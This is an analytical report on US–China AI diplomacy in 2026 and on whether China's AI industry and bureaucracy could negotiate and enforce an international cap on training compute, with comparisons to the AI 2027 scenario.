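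Triolo also said that each government would first need a domestic system requiring its big AI companies to report serious incidents to it. The two governments would then have to agree on the threshold for telling each other about an incident, and assign technical staff to handle the messages. How long the channel lasted would depend on how well it protected sensitive information.

If China took these steps, it would accept an obligation, though not a limit on what it builds. Its officials would have to report a Chinese company's failure to the US government, which restricts that company's access to chips. The United States would face the same difficulty in reporting an American company's failure to China. The first warning China sends through the channel would therefore be stronger evidence of Beijing's willingness than an announcement that the channel exists.

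### What happened in Shenzhen

Bessent raised expectations before the November exchange, saying in remarks prepared for a dinner in New York on 10 November that Trump's coming meeting with Xi in Shenzhen would advance the new dialogue. The two sides also expected to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, reports him as saying that the two countries were still establishing the alert channel.

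China's ambassador, Xie Feng, called for more cooperation in trade, technology and cultural exchange at the same dinner, according to a summary by Hong Kong's Phoenix Television (凤凰网, *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能*, 2026). The summary presents the plans for a channel and for comparing tests only as Bessent's hopes.

Trump and Xi met for about an hour on 19 November, on the sidelines of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. The Chinese government published a readout the same day, *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (2026), by 杨 and 王 of Xinhua. Xi devotes one sentence to AI, at the end of a paragraph that also covers Taiwan, trade and drugs. In the English version, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), from the Communist Party newspaper Global Times, he wants the two countries to communicate and coordinate to guard against AI's safety risks and "ensure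 that AI always remains under human control". Trump names super intelligence, along with farm products and energy, as an area for closer cooperation.

The readout contains nothing about military decisions, joint rules, testing or the incident channel. It promises only one new document, an action plan for what Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) translates as a "constructive China-U.S. relationship of strategic stability". That plan concerns the relationship as a whole.

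The Americans reported much more, in interviews and at a press conference:

- Trump told NBC on 19 November that both leaders thought at least some minimum limits on super intelligence would be good. Asked what the minimum was, he replied that they had not discussed definitions, according to 張 (2026), in *APEC｜特朗普：有與習主席討論AI 雙方一致認為設部份限制是好事*, a report from Hong Kong.
- He told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted to regulate AI for safety and would work together on reasonable rules, as Taiwan's 聯合新聞網 reported in *川習三會習近平指中美經貿加強溝通 川普稱雙方對AI監管有共識*.
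- Bessent told CNBC on 20 November that both sides agreed "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". His remarks appear in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.
- Trump told reporters the same day that "we're going to do some joint guardrails, the two of us". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), a report by the American broadcaster NPR, found no details of what the guardrails would be, when the two governments would negotiate them or how they would apply.

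Bessent's claim is the most important of these, because it would extend the 2024 understanding from nuclear weapons to all major military operations. That would be a second ban on one use of AI, and evidence against McGuire's view that nuclear weapons are a special case. But no Chinese official has confirmed it on record, whereas China's 2024 summary included the nuclear statement. Beijing's silence is not a denial, since a short readout can leave out something the two leaders agreed in conversation. Even as Bessent describes it, the promise is loose, because a general who approves a plan written by AI is "involved", and neither side has defined a major operation. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that more than a week after the meeting, neither government had explained how the understanding would work or who would monitor it.

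The attendees suggest a broad leaders' meeting more than a technical session on AI. The officials 聯合新聞網 lists on the two sides include those responsible for foreign affairs, finance, trade and economic planning, but none from a defence or science ministry.

The two leaders discussed AI by the November deadline, and Bessent had presented their meeting as part of the dialogue, but it is much less clear that the dialogue itself convened. In the Chinese readout and the American interviews, nobody mentions a separate session of officials or an exchange of testing methods. Trade officials, by contrast, did hold their own session. China's commerce ministry announced on 19 November that the new US–China Board of Trade had first met, by video, on the 13th, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. The details of the incident channel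 were still unsettled on the day of the summit, according to the Brazilian magazine Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA*.

The White House had not released a readout to compare with the Chinese text when HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* appeared, shortly after the meeting. Trump and Xi are expected to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

| Meeting | Kind of commitment | What both governments reported | What only one reported |
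|---|---|---|---|
| California, November 2023 | Talks | Officials would meet to discuss AI | – |
| Geneva, May 2024 | Talks | A constructive exchange of views | US: Chinese misuse of AI. China: a protest at American restrictions |
| Lima, November 2024 | Ban on one use | Humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons | – |
| Beijing, May 2026 | Talks | A new dialogue on AI | – |
| Washington, September 2026 | Talks and incident notification | A regular dialogue | US: both leaders adopted the term "super intelligence" |
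| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Talks; a possible ban on one use | The leaders discussed cooperation on AI | US: human involvement in major military operations, and future "joint guardrails" |

### Commitments that no state has made

Neither China nor the United States has promised the other that it will test models before release, cap its training runs or admit inspectors.

The European Union and China both have rules on testing, but these are domestic requirements, not promises to a rival power. The EU requires companies to evaluate their most capable models. China requires a security assessment and registration before a company offers many generative AI services to the public. The Chinese rules focus heavily on the content a model may produce, but they show that Beijing can make companies submit to checks before a launch.

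The exchange of testing methods that Bessent described would add a topic for talks but would not oblige anyone to test. In May, Singer had recommended starting with such an exchange. He noted that tests for extreme risks are immature and mostly unstandardised in both countries, so the two governments would have little to write into a rule yet. He also wanted each side to withhold some information, such as its techniques for making a model disclose sensitive data and specialist biological knowledge that might raise the risk of misuse.

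No two governments have agreed to cap the compute they use for training or the number of AI chips they own. Nor has any state opened its data centres to a rival's inspectors to verify such a cap. The draft treaty of 2025 contains both measures, but no government has adopted it. China's absence from agreements of this kind is therefore not evidence of whether it would join one. Its decisions not to sign the statements in Seoul in 2024 and at the military conferences are more informative, because other governments accepted those texts.

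The American position makes an early test unlikely. Trump told the APEC meeting that the United States opposed any "globalist" regulation of AI and would not allow it, according to Veja and Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). His "joint guardrails" might become an offer Beijing has to answer, but by the end of November they had no content.

McGuire considers China "extremely unlikely" to accept anything that meaningfully constrains its ability to close the gap with the United States. After the September summit, he told a panel that its limited results might be close to the most the relationship could bear. Nothing China has signed so far contradicts him, since none of it would slow down a Chinese AI company. But his prediction is about an offer that would leave China behind, which Plan A would not do.

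## A single national AI project and the industry China has

If Beijing agreed to limits on AI, it would have to impose them on the organisations that build AI in China. In *AI 2027*, the state merges the leading ones into a collective around DeepCent, a fictional company. China's actual AI industry still consists of competing companies, though the date when the merger begins in the story has passed.

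### The merger in *AI 2027*

In the story by Kokotajlo and colleagues, the merging companies share only ideas in mid-2026 because they are busy finishing their existing work. By the end of the year they share model weights and divide tasks among their data centres, so one campus might train a new model while another runs experiments. Meanwhile, the government creates a Centralized Development Zone at the Tianwan nuclear power plant, with a giant data centre and highly secure homes and offices for the researchers.

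The scenario measures compute in H100-equivalents, the number of H100 chips that would provide the same computing power. It gives China 3 million of them in mid-2026, twice as many as a year earlier.

| Date in the story | China's AI compute working for the collective | China's AI compute at Tianwan | New chips going to Tianwan | Size of the site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2026 | Almost 50% | Not stated | Over 80% | Power for the world's largest single cluster, but not yet the chips |
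| February 2027 | Not stated | 40% | About 80% | 2 million H100-equivalents, 2 GW |
| August 2027 | 75% | 60% | Close to 100% | 5 million H100-equivalents, 4 GW |

Kokotajlo and colleagues write that DeepCent has almost all of China's compute working for it by August 2027, but their breakdown adds up to only 75%, with 60% at Tianwan and 15% elsewhere. Most of the rest runs ordinary services, such as video and post recommendations. The August figures imply a national total of about 8.3 million H100-equivalents.

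The merger makes sense in the story because China has too few chips to split them among rivals. By August 2027, centralisation is its only advantage over the Americans. The American president also considers nationalising his leading company, but his advisers from the technology industry tell him this would "kill the goose that lays the golden eggs". Chinese officials could easily think the same about their own companies, but none of them says so in the story.

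### The companies that build AI in China

China's industry minister counts more than 6,200 companies in the country's core AI industry, according to Exame's *China quer quadruplicar capacidade de computação para IA até 2030* (2026). The best-known developers of large models include the internet companies Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent, and the start-ups DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai (also known as Zhipu). The Information's *China's AI Model Race Is Just Getting More Crowded* reports that the phone maker Xiaomi, the food delivery company Meituan and the video game developer miHoYo have joined them. These three newcomers would have little reason to start building their own models if they expected the government to merge them into a rival's project.

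Many smaller companies are disappearing. About 80,000 Chinese AI companies have dissolved or deregistered in two years, a count that must use a much looser definition of an AI company than the minister's. Wang, in *Why China’s AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy*, thinks these failures probably result from Beijing's deliberate policy of financing many young companies at once, as it did with solar panels and electric vehicles. If AI follows the same course, the industry will consolidate as weak companies fail, without Beijing ordering the strong ones to merge.

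DeepSeek would be the obvious candidate to lead a national project, and its finances show how involved the state has become. In June 2026 it raised more than 50 billion yuan, about $7.4 billion, in its first round of outside investment. The Decoder's *DeepSeek takes outside money for the first time* reports that most investors had to put their money into a partnership managed by DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, where they have no votes and cannot withdraw for five years. Only the state's AI investment fund could invest directly and vote. Liang put in about 20 billion yuan, and *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry* (Jiang, 2026) reports that the deal strengthened his control.

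DeepSeek raised nearly $16 billion in a second funding round in October from private technology investors and some of China's most powerful state institutions, according to The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding*. Khaleej Times' *DeepSeek to raise at least $12 billion in Tencent-backed funding* (2026) reports that the company has also hired a bank to prepare for a possible listing on Shanghai's STAR Market. The state now has a say in DeepSeek, but the company does not look like a nationalised laboratory, since its founder is raising private money and considering a stock market listing.

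Most Chinese developers also publish the weights of their models, so anyone can download and run the models. Chinese companies can therefore study and build on each other's releases, which gives them some of the benefits of the collective in *AI 2027*. But foreigners can do the same, and a government trying to win a secret race would presumably stop developers from publishing weights.

### AI Plus and the local programmes

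Unlike the fictional project, the State Council's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 aims to spread AI quickly through six areas, including scientific research and public administration, and to have AI applications reach 90% of large parts of the economy within five years. In *China Wants to Integrate AI Into 90 Percent of Its Economy*, Singer (2025) explains that the method copies an earlier campaign to spread the internet. The central government signals what it wants, and local governments and private investors supply the money and the projects. Many of these projects fail, but enough succeed for the economy to grow. The method needs many companies and cities trying different things, so a single secret laboratory would contribute little to it.

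China's real leadership seems to share the fictional General Secretary's early preference for physical industry, though it spends heavily on AI. According to Enikos' *Σι Τζινπίνγκ*, a Greek summary of a New York Times report, the leadership prioritizes immediate uses in factories, hospitals and schools over artificial general intelligence. Xi visited a technology park near Beijing in February 2026 and said that China must make full use of its ability to concentrate resources on major undertakings. Those words could justify a single national project, but the park houses hundreds of companies, and the city government gives companies free computing power worth tens of millions of dollars.

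Parts of the Chinese state want artificial general intelligence, but they are pursuing it in several ways. *Wuhan's AI Development* (Hannas, Chang and Chou, 2025) describes two state-backed programmes in one development zone in Wuhan. In the first, the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation and Huawei supply AI to local industry and develop a large model that handles several kinds of data. In the second, an institute led by Peking University is building a "social simulator", a virtual society of millions of people intended to help officials govern and to let AI learn from human activity. The researchers behind the two programmes belong to China's two largest state-funded blocs working on general AI, and neither bloc has absorbed the other.

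In *How China's AI diffusion plan could backfire*, Singer warns that local governments may waste a great deal of money competing with one another unless they coordinate. In 2025 he also expected a shortage of private investment to hold the plan back, because Chinese AI start-ups had raised only $4.7 billion in the second quarter, the lowest figure in a decade. DeepSeek has since raised more than three times as much in a single round. That is good news for the leading developers, but it doesn't show that investors will pay for years of work on software for hospitals and factories.

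### What the state can make companies do

Yu (2026), in *China's Approach to AI*, uses the phrase "managed pluralism", which suits an industry where companies compete while officials control much of what those companies need.

Many AI services need approval before they can launch in China, and regulators continue to watch companies afterwards. InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій* (2026) cites a report that the cyberspace regulator was investigating DeepSeek and Moonshot AI on suspicion of passing users' queries to Claude, an American model. The state was therefore reportedly investigating two of China's leading developers at a time when *AI 2027* has it bringing such companies together.

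The government also influences which chips companies buy. The Standard's *China prepares US$295 billion plan to fund nationwide AI buildout* describes guidance that requires any new data centre receiving state money to use only Chinese AI chips. For private purchases, officials appear to decide case by case. Exame reports that the government let DeepSeek buy Nvidia's H200 chips early in 2026, while Information Age's *China restricts travel of AI experts amid tech war* quotes President Trump as saying that Beijing had broadly refused such purchases because "they want to develop their own". Such refusals leave Chinese developers with less computing power in the short term, which Beijing was apparently willing to accept to support its chip makers.

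Beijing has tightened control over people fastest. It had long restricted foreign travel by nuclear scientists, prominent academics and executives of state companies. In May 2026, The Straits Times' *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms* reported that leading AI staff at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek now needed approval to go abroad. Officials decide whom to restrict by their importance to the country, so even a junior researcher could be restricted. Rules in force since 15 September let the authorities stop people from leaving if they might endanger the security of China's industry or technology. By the end of September, the spouses and children of some executives needed approval even for a short holiday, according to Newtalk's *愈管愈寬* (2026), a Taiwanese summary of Bloomberg's reporting.

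Beijing has also undone a completed deal, demanding that Meta reverse its roughly $2 billion purchase of Manus, an AI company that began in China and moved to Singapore. The authorities reportedly barred two of Manus's co-founders from leaving China during their investigation.

Beijing could restrict open-weight releases next. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026) reported in July that the commerce ministry had spent about a month talking to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting foreign access to the most advanced models. The talks covered unreleased models and tougher penalties for stealing AI technology, and as of July the ministry had not reached a decision. The News International's *China may restrict access to its most advanced AI models* quotes Singer's view that China will have to accept that some models will eventually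 become dangerous.

These measures show that Beijing can impose significant burdens on its best AI companies without owning them. Almost all the measures keep technology and talent in China or help Chinese chip makers. They are good evidence that Beijing could enforce a limit on AI development, but not that it wants one.

### How much of the forecast came true

By mid-2026, the Chinese state was more involved in AI, as Kokotajlo and colleagues had predicted, but there was no public sign of the merger of AI companies into a single national project. The government was pooling computing power while leaving the companies that develop models separate.

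The plan that most resembles the fictional project is a network of data centres that would cost about 2 trillion yuan, or $295 billion, over five years. China's main planning agency was helping to draft it in June 2026. State companies such as China Mobile and China Telecom would run most of the data centres, and Chinese suppliers would provide at least 80% of the chips and other technology. The total excludes spending by private companies such as Alibaba and Tencent, according to Interfax's *КНР за пять лет вложит $295 млрд в строительство национальной сети дата-центров*. It was unclear how the network would work alongside private data centres, although the planners wanted to link them by 2028. The discussions were still at an early stage in June 2026, but by that date in *AI 2027*, almost half of China's AI compute is already working for DeepCent.

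The network is also spread across the country. China Daily's *China bolsters construction of national computing network* (2026) reports that officials have approved 17 regional nodes and that more than 70 links connect the main computing hubs with other regions. Leaders formally adopted the idea of the network in April, alongside similar networks for water, electricity and logistics.

China reported 2,185 exaflops of AI computing capacity in June 2026. An exaflop is a billion billion operations per second, so if one H100 performs about a million billion operations per second, China's total is about 2.2 million H100-equivalents, compared with 3 million in the scenario. The comparison is rough because official totals may count chips differently, but it suggests that the scenario forecast how much compute China would have more accurately than how the state would organise it.

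The industry ministry's targets are much further from the scenario's later figures. The ministry wants 9,800 exaflops by 2030, or about 9.8 million H100-equivalents, which is only slightly more than the national total that *AI 2027* gives for August 2027. The largest clusters in the plan would combine up to 100,000 chips. Even if every Chinese chip were as good as an H100, it would take fifty clusters of that size to match the fictional site at Tianwan.

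In October 2026 the Chinese government also set up a central state-owned company to combine data that regions and industries now hold separately, according to The News International's *China establishes state-owned national data group to fuel AI and digital economy*. Telecom operators and power utilities back the company.

A secret project remains possible. In the story, the companies begin by exchanging ideas, which the government could order without outsiders noticing. Transferring half the country's AI compute would be much harder to hide, because Alibaba, ByteDance and their rivals need those chips to serve customers. The merger could also come later than Kokotajlo and colleagues expected. Once state companies run a linked network of data centres, officials could direct much of its capacity to one developer faster than they could today.

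### Whether a national project would make limits easier to accept

A single state project would have some advantages for a negotiator. The government would know what its researchers were doing and, as their employer, could order them to stop. Foreign inspectors would have an obvious place to start, because a site that uses 4 GW of electricity is hard to conceal.

But by the scenario's own numbers, inspecting one site would not be enough. In August 2027, 40% of China's AI compute, about 3.3 million H100-equivalents, is outside Tianwan. That is more than the whole country had a year earlier. The Americans would still need access to many other places, and Beijing would have to decide whether to allow it.

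The project would also give Beijing reasons to keep inspectors out. In the story, Tianwan's computers are cut off from outside networks and its teams are cut off from one another. Admitting inspectors would weaken that protection against cyberattacks. Inspectors might also find proof that DeepCent has been using weights stolen from OpenBrain. The Pentagon is preparing plans to attack Chinese data centres, and anything inspectors learned about the site could help it choose targets. Having so much compute in one vulnerable place might therefore make Beijing want a deal but refuse inspections.

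Prestige would probably make a single national project even harder to limit. A leader who had staked national pride on it would have to slow it down under an agreement with the United States, and the public and the party would know that the project was his. If private companies were building the models, he could present a limit as regulation. This is speculation, because no Chinese leader has faced the choice, but Beijing's treatment of Manus suggests that it has few qualms about sacrificing private companies' interests to national policy.

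A dispersed industry would not make it harder for Beijing to sign an agreement, since a government can sign on behalf of companies it doesn't own. The difficulty of enforcing a limit would depend on how low it was. If it applied only to the largest training runs, very few companies would have enough chips to break it. The state already watches these companies closely, and most of the other 6,200 companies would hardly notice the limit. DeepSeek's investors would have more reason to object, since Liang told them he puts developing general AI ahead of short-term profit, but the state is one of those investors.

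A low limit would be far harder to enforce. Wuhan's AI Computing Center alone had a capacity of 400 petaflops in September 2024, or roughly 400 H100-equivalents. That is 25 times the largest cluster that the 2025 draft treaty would allow outside monitored sites. It served about 300 companies. The city's supercomputing centre is next door and its users include the defence sector, so even a routine visit would bring foreign inspectors close to military work. China would have to open many sites like this one to inspectors, and the local governments that built them to attract AI companies would have little reason to help.

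No agreement could recall the model weights that Chinese companies have already released, so a cap on training would restrict only future models. But foreigners can test open models without asking Beijing, which gives them some idea of how advanced Chinese AI is. They would lose much of that information if Beijing adopted the restrictions it was considering in July.

The AI Plus plan similarly affects what Beijing would give up in a deal. A cap on the largest training runs would defeat the purpose of a national project to build the most powerful model, but it would still let China put existing models into factories, hospitals and government offices, which is most of what the plan asks for. A treaty that also required tracking every chip and inspecting every sizeable data centre would extend to the whole economy that AI Plus is trying to transform. With the industry it has now, Beijing could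 probably accept a high cap on training more easily than it could in *AI 2027*, but it would find thorough inspection more intrusive.

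## One leader's choice or a bureaucratic process

*AI 2027* and Plan A usually have one leader decide for China when its position on limits matters most. The General Secretary offers Washington concessions, or Xi bans a promising Chinese technique after a phone call. Both scenarios include little about the officials and companies that would have to carry out the leader's promises.

### Two models of a government decision

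The unitary model treats a state as one person who weighs the available options and picks the best. Under this model, predicting China's response to an offer requires working out what Xi wants and believes. In the bureaucratic model, policy results from bargaining among ministries, regulators, companies, provinces and the military. Each has its own aims, and the resulting policy may be one that none of them wanted.

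The political scientist Graham Allison made this contrast famous in *Essence of Decision* (1971), which explains the Cuban missile crisis first as a rational actor's choice, then as the result of large organisations following their routines, and finally as the result of senior officials bargaining with one another. The bureaucratic model combines the second and third explanations. Routines explain some Soviet actions that a single planner who wanted secrecy would hardly have chosen. Soviet crews built their missile sites in Cuba to the same layout they used at home and at first left them uncamouflaged, so American analysts recognised them in photographs.

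The bureaucratic model that specialists apply to China is called fragmented authoritarianism. *Bureaucracy, Politics, and Decision Making in Post-Mao China* (Lieberthal and Lampton, 1992) describes authority "below the very peak" of the system as fragmented and disjointed. A project often needs the agreement of several bodies, none of which can give orders to the others, so each can withhold its agreement until it gets something in return. The economic reforms of the 1980s made this bargaining more common. Local governments acquired money outside the central budget, and officials could argue for a losing proposal with less fear of a purge.

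The evidence for the bargaining model of Chinese policymaking came mostly from economic ministries, and no foreign scholar had regular access to serving ministers or anyone above them. Lieberthal and Lampton found much less bargaining in education, personnel management and the military. A limit on AI would affect data centres and chip factories, where the model has the best support, but also military computing, where it has little.

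The choice of model affects how to read Chinese statements. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo from the institute that wrote the draft treaty, collects remarks by Xi, the premier, an ambassador, a standards committee and several academics. It identifies each speaker but presents all the remarks as signals from China. If China is a unitary actor, together they are strong evidence that Beijing is willing to accept limits. But if policy comes from bargaining, a Tsinghua University scholar who warns about AI may be trying to persuade the leadership, and his warning is weak evidence that he has succeeded.

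### Who would handle an AI agreement

Two accounts of the Chinese bureaucracy appeared after the Beijing summit of May 2026, when both governments had to decide whom to send to the new dialogue. They are Sheehan's *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?* and Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (2026). Sheehan warns that outsiders find the turf wars hard to follow and that parts of his account are informed speculation. The table draws on both accounts for what each body does now. Its last column is an inference, since no agreement to limit compute exists.

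| Body | Work on AI | Probable part in a compute agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign Ministry | Represents China in international talks; its arms control department coordinates the ministry's AI work | Negotiates the text |
| Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) | Writes and enforces most binding AI rules; registers models | Turns the limit into a rule for companies |
| National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) | Plans the economy, coordinates AI policy across ministries and leads AI Plus | Reconciles the limit with plans for new data centres |
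| Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) | Promotes industrial uses of AI; its institutes write standards and test products | Supplies technical expertise |
| Ministry of Science and Technology | Funds research and advises party leaders on where science is heading | Advises on what the limit would cost and prevent |
| Ministry of State Security | Gathers foreign intelligence and helps test for cyber weaknesses | Watches for American cheating and protects Chinese secrets |
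| People's Liberation Army (PLA) | Develops military uses of AI | Seeks exemptions for military computers |
| TC260, a standards committee under the CAC | Writes technical standards and a framework of AI risks | Defines how to measure training compute |
| China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) | Speaks for China among foreign safety institutes | Provides experts, with no power to enforce |

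The ministries, the CAC and the NDRC write almost all of China's AI regulations. The party commissions and the State Council above them set the direction and approve the results, but rarely work on the details. Different members of the leadership oversee different bodies. Cai Qi, Xi's chief of staff, chairs the commission above the CAC. Executive Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang oversees science and economic planning, and in May 2026 he toured data centres to push for building more compute, according to Trivium China (2026), a consultancy that follows Chinese policy. Asia Society thinks Xi has deliberately balanced these portfolios instead of putting all of AI under one chain of command.

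The military has its own channel, which does not go through the Foreign Ministry. Teams under the party's Central Military Commission look for commercial breakthroughs in cities such as Xi'an and Shenzhen, connect them to military users and pass assessments upwards.

In both accounts, the people with the relevant skills often lack power. Sheehan observes that the Chinese officials who are best at dealing with Americans often have little power at home, while powerful officials often have little experience of foreigners or interest in meeting them. Asia Society finds an "expertise-authority gap" in both Beijing and Washington, in which the people who can test advanced models lack the authority to act on the results. China's Foreign Ministry, whose North America department led the delegation to Geneva in 2024, has neither the rank nor the technical staff to direct the NDRC, the CAC or the PLA.

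By September 2026 the talks had moved into a trade channel. China's commerce ministry announced that the two countries had held their first AI dialogue as part of their regular economic and trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). One advantage of this channel is that Vice Premier He Lifeng, who leads the trade talks for China, used to run the NDRC and still has allies there, and the NDRC has taken on some of China's AI diplomacy. In July it issued a plan whose eight initiatives include wider access to computing power and collaboration on safety, according to LexisNexis China's *Action Plan for AI Cooperation and Development Released* (2026). But He Lifeng has no obvious authority over the security services or the army, and a limit on compute would need the cooperation of both.

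### How China got an AI safety association

Outsiders can follow one small Chinese decision about AI safety, the creation of CnAISDA, from beginning to end. In 2024 the Biden administration was preparing the first meeting of an international network of AI safety institutes, government-backed bodies that work on reducing AI risks. Sheehan reports that foreign contacts told China it would need its own institute to even be considered for an invitation. Leading Chinese experts who were worried about AI safety then pressed the government to create one.

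In July 2024, at a meeting known as the Third Plenum, the party leadership set the goal of "establishing an AI safety supervision and regulation system", without specifying which risks the system should address. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) compares two readings of that goal. The official explanation mentioned jobs, privacy and the norms of international relations. A senior official from Jiangsu province, writing in the party's newspaper, called for research on keeping general-purpose models safe and controllable.

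Several groups then tried to become the national institute, and parts of the bureaucracy competed to control it. New organisations appeared in Beijing and Shanghai, and some websites claimed to represent an institute that didn't yet exist. The government eventually put existing organisations into a coalition, which debuted at the Paris summit in February 2025. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* points out that the coalition's Chinese name uses the word for a network, not an association.

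The association's members include Tsinghua University, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, the Shanghai AI Lab and two research bodies linked to MIIT. One of these two, the China Center for Information Industry Development, has so little connection with AI safety that Singer and colleagues wonder whether it is there to advocate for industrial growth. Prominent figures behind the association include Andrew Yao, who won the Turing Award in computer science, and Xue Lan, an adviser to the State Council. Its address and telephone number are at Tsinghua. Sheehan's contacts told him the association comes under the NDRC, although it isn't formally part of the government.

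CnAISDA does not test models itself, though some of its members do, and it cannot give companies orders. DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) describes it as a way to gain a say internationally after the other institutes had left China out. Singer and colleagues likewise think the government backed it mainly to take part in global discussions, although they believe its leading experts are sincerely worried about catastrophe.

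The unitary model can explain this outcome, since a leader who wanted a voice abroad without burdening Chinese companies might have designed much the same body. It explains less well the months of rival bids and a solution that included nearly every bidder. The safety experts gained a platform without taking powers from any ministry, but a future agreement to limit compute would not satisfy everyone in this way.

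### A compute cap, from approval to written rule

Suppose Xi and an American president agree that no developer in either country may use more than 10²⁶ FLOP to train a model, about five times the estimate for GPT-4.

Xi's approval would depend partly on what his officials told him. Warnings about dangerous models would probably reach him quickly through the CAC and Cai Qi. Ding's side of the government, which is trying to build more data centres, would have reason to argue for a higher ceiling. The military could ask him privately for an exemption. If Xi wanted an agreement quickly, he might settle the principle with the Americans and leave the exceptions to his officials.

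Regulators would then have to write the rule, and China has no comprehensive AI law to amend. Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* explains that the CAC and other authorities regulate mostly through separate measures for particular technologies, and that the draft AI laws written by scholars have no legal force. The cap would probably become another such measure. The CAC would be the obvious agency to write it, but its rules have mainly concerned what models may output, while the NDRC plans the country's compute and MIIT deals with industry, so the three would probably have to draft it together.

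In May 2026, Chinese agencies jointly issued guidance on AI agents, which Trivium China describes as an attempt to speed up development and strengthen security at the same time. A compute cap is harder to draft with both aims, because its purpose is to slow some development.

Chinese AI rules can also change a lot during drafting. The first draft of the 2023 generative AI rules was restrictive, but the final version gave development and security equal weight. Singer and colleagues link the change to the party's wish to revive the economy after the pandemic lockdowns. The case suggests that a cap Xi approved in a moment of alarm could look different by the time officials published it. It doesn't show that ministries can weaken a rule against the leader's wishes, because the pressure to loosen the rules came partly from the top.

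TC260 would probably have to decide whether the standard applies the cap to each stage of a model's training or to all the stages together. If it applied the cap to each stage, a company could use 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP for initial training and the same amount for later training. Each stage would be legal, but the total would be 1.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP, 80% above the figure the two presidents had agreed. The Americans would call this cheating, and Chinese officials could reply that the company had followed the rule.

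### Provinces, companies and the *A Narrow Path* red-team

Another treaty plan, *A Narrow Path*, shows what can go wrong after a treaty is drafted. In it, the campaign group ControlAI proposes a 20-year moratorium on the most powerful models and licences for models above a certain size. In each country, regulators who are adequately independent of politicians would enforce these rules. They could stop training runs, prosecute people and, in extreme cases, dissolve companies.

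In 2025, ControlAI and Apart Research hosted a red-teaming exercise in which participants looked for ways the plan could fail. One participant examined how it would work in China and found four weak points: the regulators, the local governments, the companies and, eventually, the national government.

A Chinese regulator cannot be independent in the way the plan requires, because central leaders, local officials and favoured companies can all put pressure on it. The red-teamer imagined small concessions adding up. The regulator overlooks part of one training run, then accepts a lenient test, and before long a company is close to superintelligence and the regulator has either missed it or gone along with it.

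The red-teamer's counterexample is China's civil nuclear industry, which by most accounts is regulated well without independent regulators. The China Atomic Energy Authority and the National Nuclear Safety Administration both sit inside party-led ministries and work alongside inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency. The red-teamer concluded that an AI treaty should require competent regulators whose work others can check, rather than independent ones. This is a useful correction to *A Narrow Path*, but nuclear power is easier to regulate than AI. A few state-owned companies run China's reactors, and a reactor is hard to hide. Many leading AI developers are private rivals, and a training run can look much like other data-centre work from the outside.

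Local governments would be a problem even with a good national regulator, because local officials advance their careers through growth and investment. During the air pollution campaign of 2013 to 2017, local governments in the provinces of Hebei and Shandong protected their industries by under-reporting emissions, switching off monitors and delaying enforcement. This changed only when Beijing sent its own inspection teams. Under a compute cap, a city that had used a subsidised data centre to attract an AI company might be equally reluctant to report that company to Beijing.

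How well officials obeyed the rule would depend partly on how Beijing worded it. A study in Lieberthal and Lampton's book, about a policy of retiring older officials, found that middle-ranking staff treated vague instructions much as if there were no policy. They were more likely to act on clear, detailed instructions that reduced their own risk. A cap stated as a single number and checked by central inspectors would therefore be more likely to be obeyed than an instruction to balance safety and growth.

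Companies could evade the cap too. The red-teamer described a developer that trains several parts of a model separately, each below the threshold, then merges them into a much more capable system. Companies might also conceal how much compute they have. According to Asia Society, they have reportedly resisted early attempts to inventory their data, and a list of their chips could be just as commercially sensitive.

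Yet Beijing can get companies to comply quickly when its demand is simple. Singer notes that in 2025 technology companies switched off AI functions nationwide during the four-day university entrance exam to prevent cheating. Compliance was easy to check because any student could see whether a chatbot refused to answer, whereas people outside a company cannot easily check what its chips are training.

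The red-teamer suggested enforcing the rules through the existing party committees inside technology companies. This might work, and it would also help against disobedient provinces. But it would not address the fourth weak point, because it relies on the central government to police everyone else. If the leadership itself decided to abandon the treaty, the same committees could help companies hide their work.

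In *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, Singer and Sheehan (2025) find that Chinese AI policy has moved back and forth between control and growth since 2017, depending on how the leadership saw the country's technology and economy. Beijing could therefore enforce a cap on AI strictly in one period and neglect it in the next without formally withdrawing from it.

### What centralisation under Xi changes

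Much of the research on fragmented authoritarianism describes the China of the 1980s, and Xi has concentrated power since then. *The End of Fragmented Authoritarianism?* (Japan Forum on International Relations, 2021) uses the policy of combining military and civilian industry to test whether the theory still holds. Under Deng Xiaoping, leaders experimented in individual policy areas and gave local governments considerable freedom. The paper contrasts this with Xi's preference for sweeping reforms that the party centre coordinates. The party has also tightened its control of technology policy. In 2023 it revived a central commission on science and technology and made the science ministry its office.

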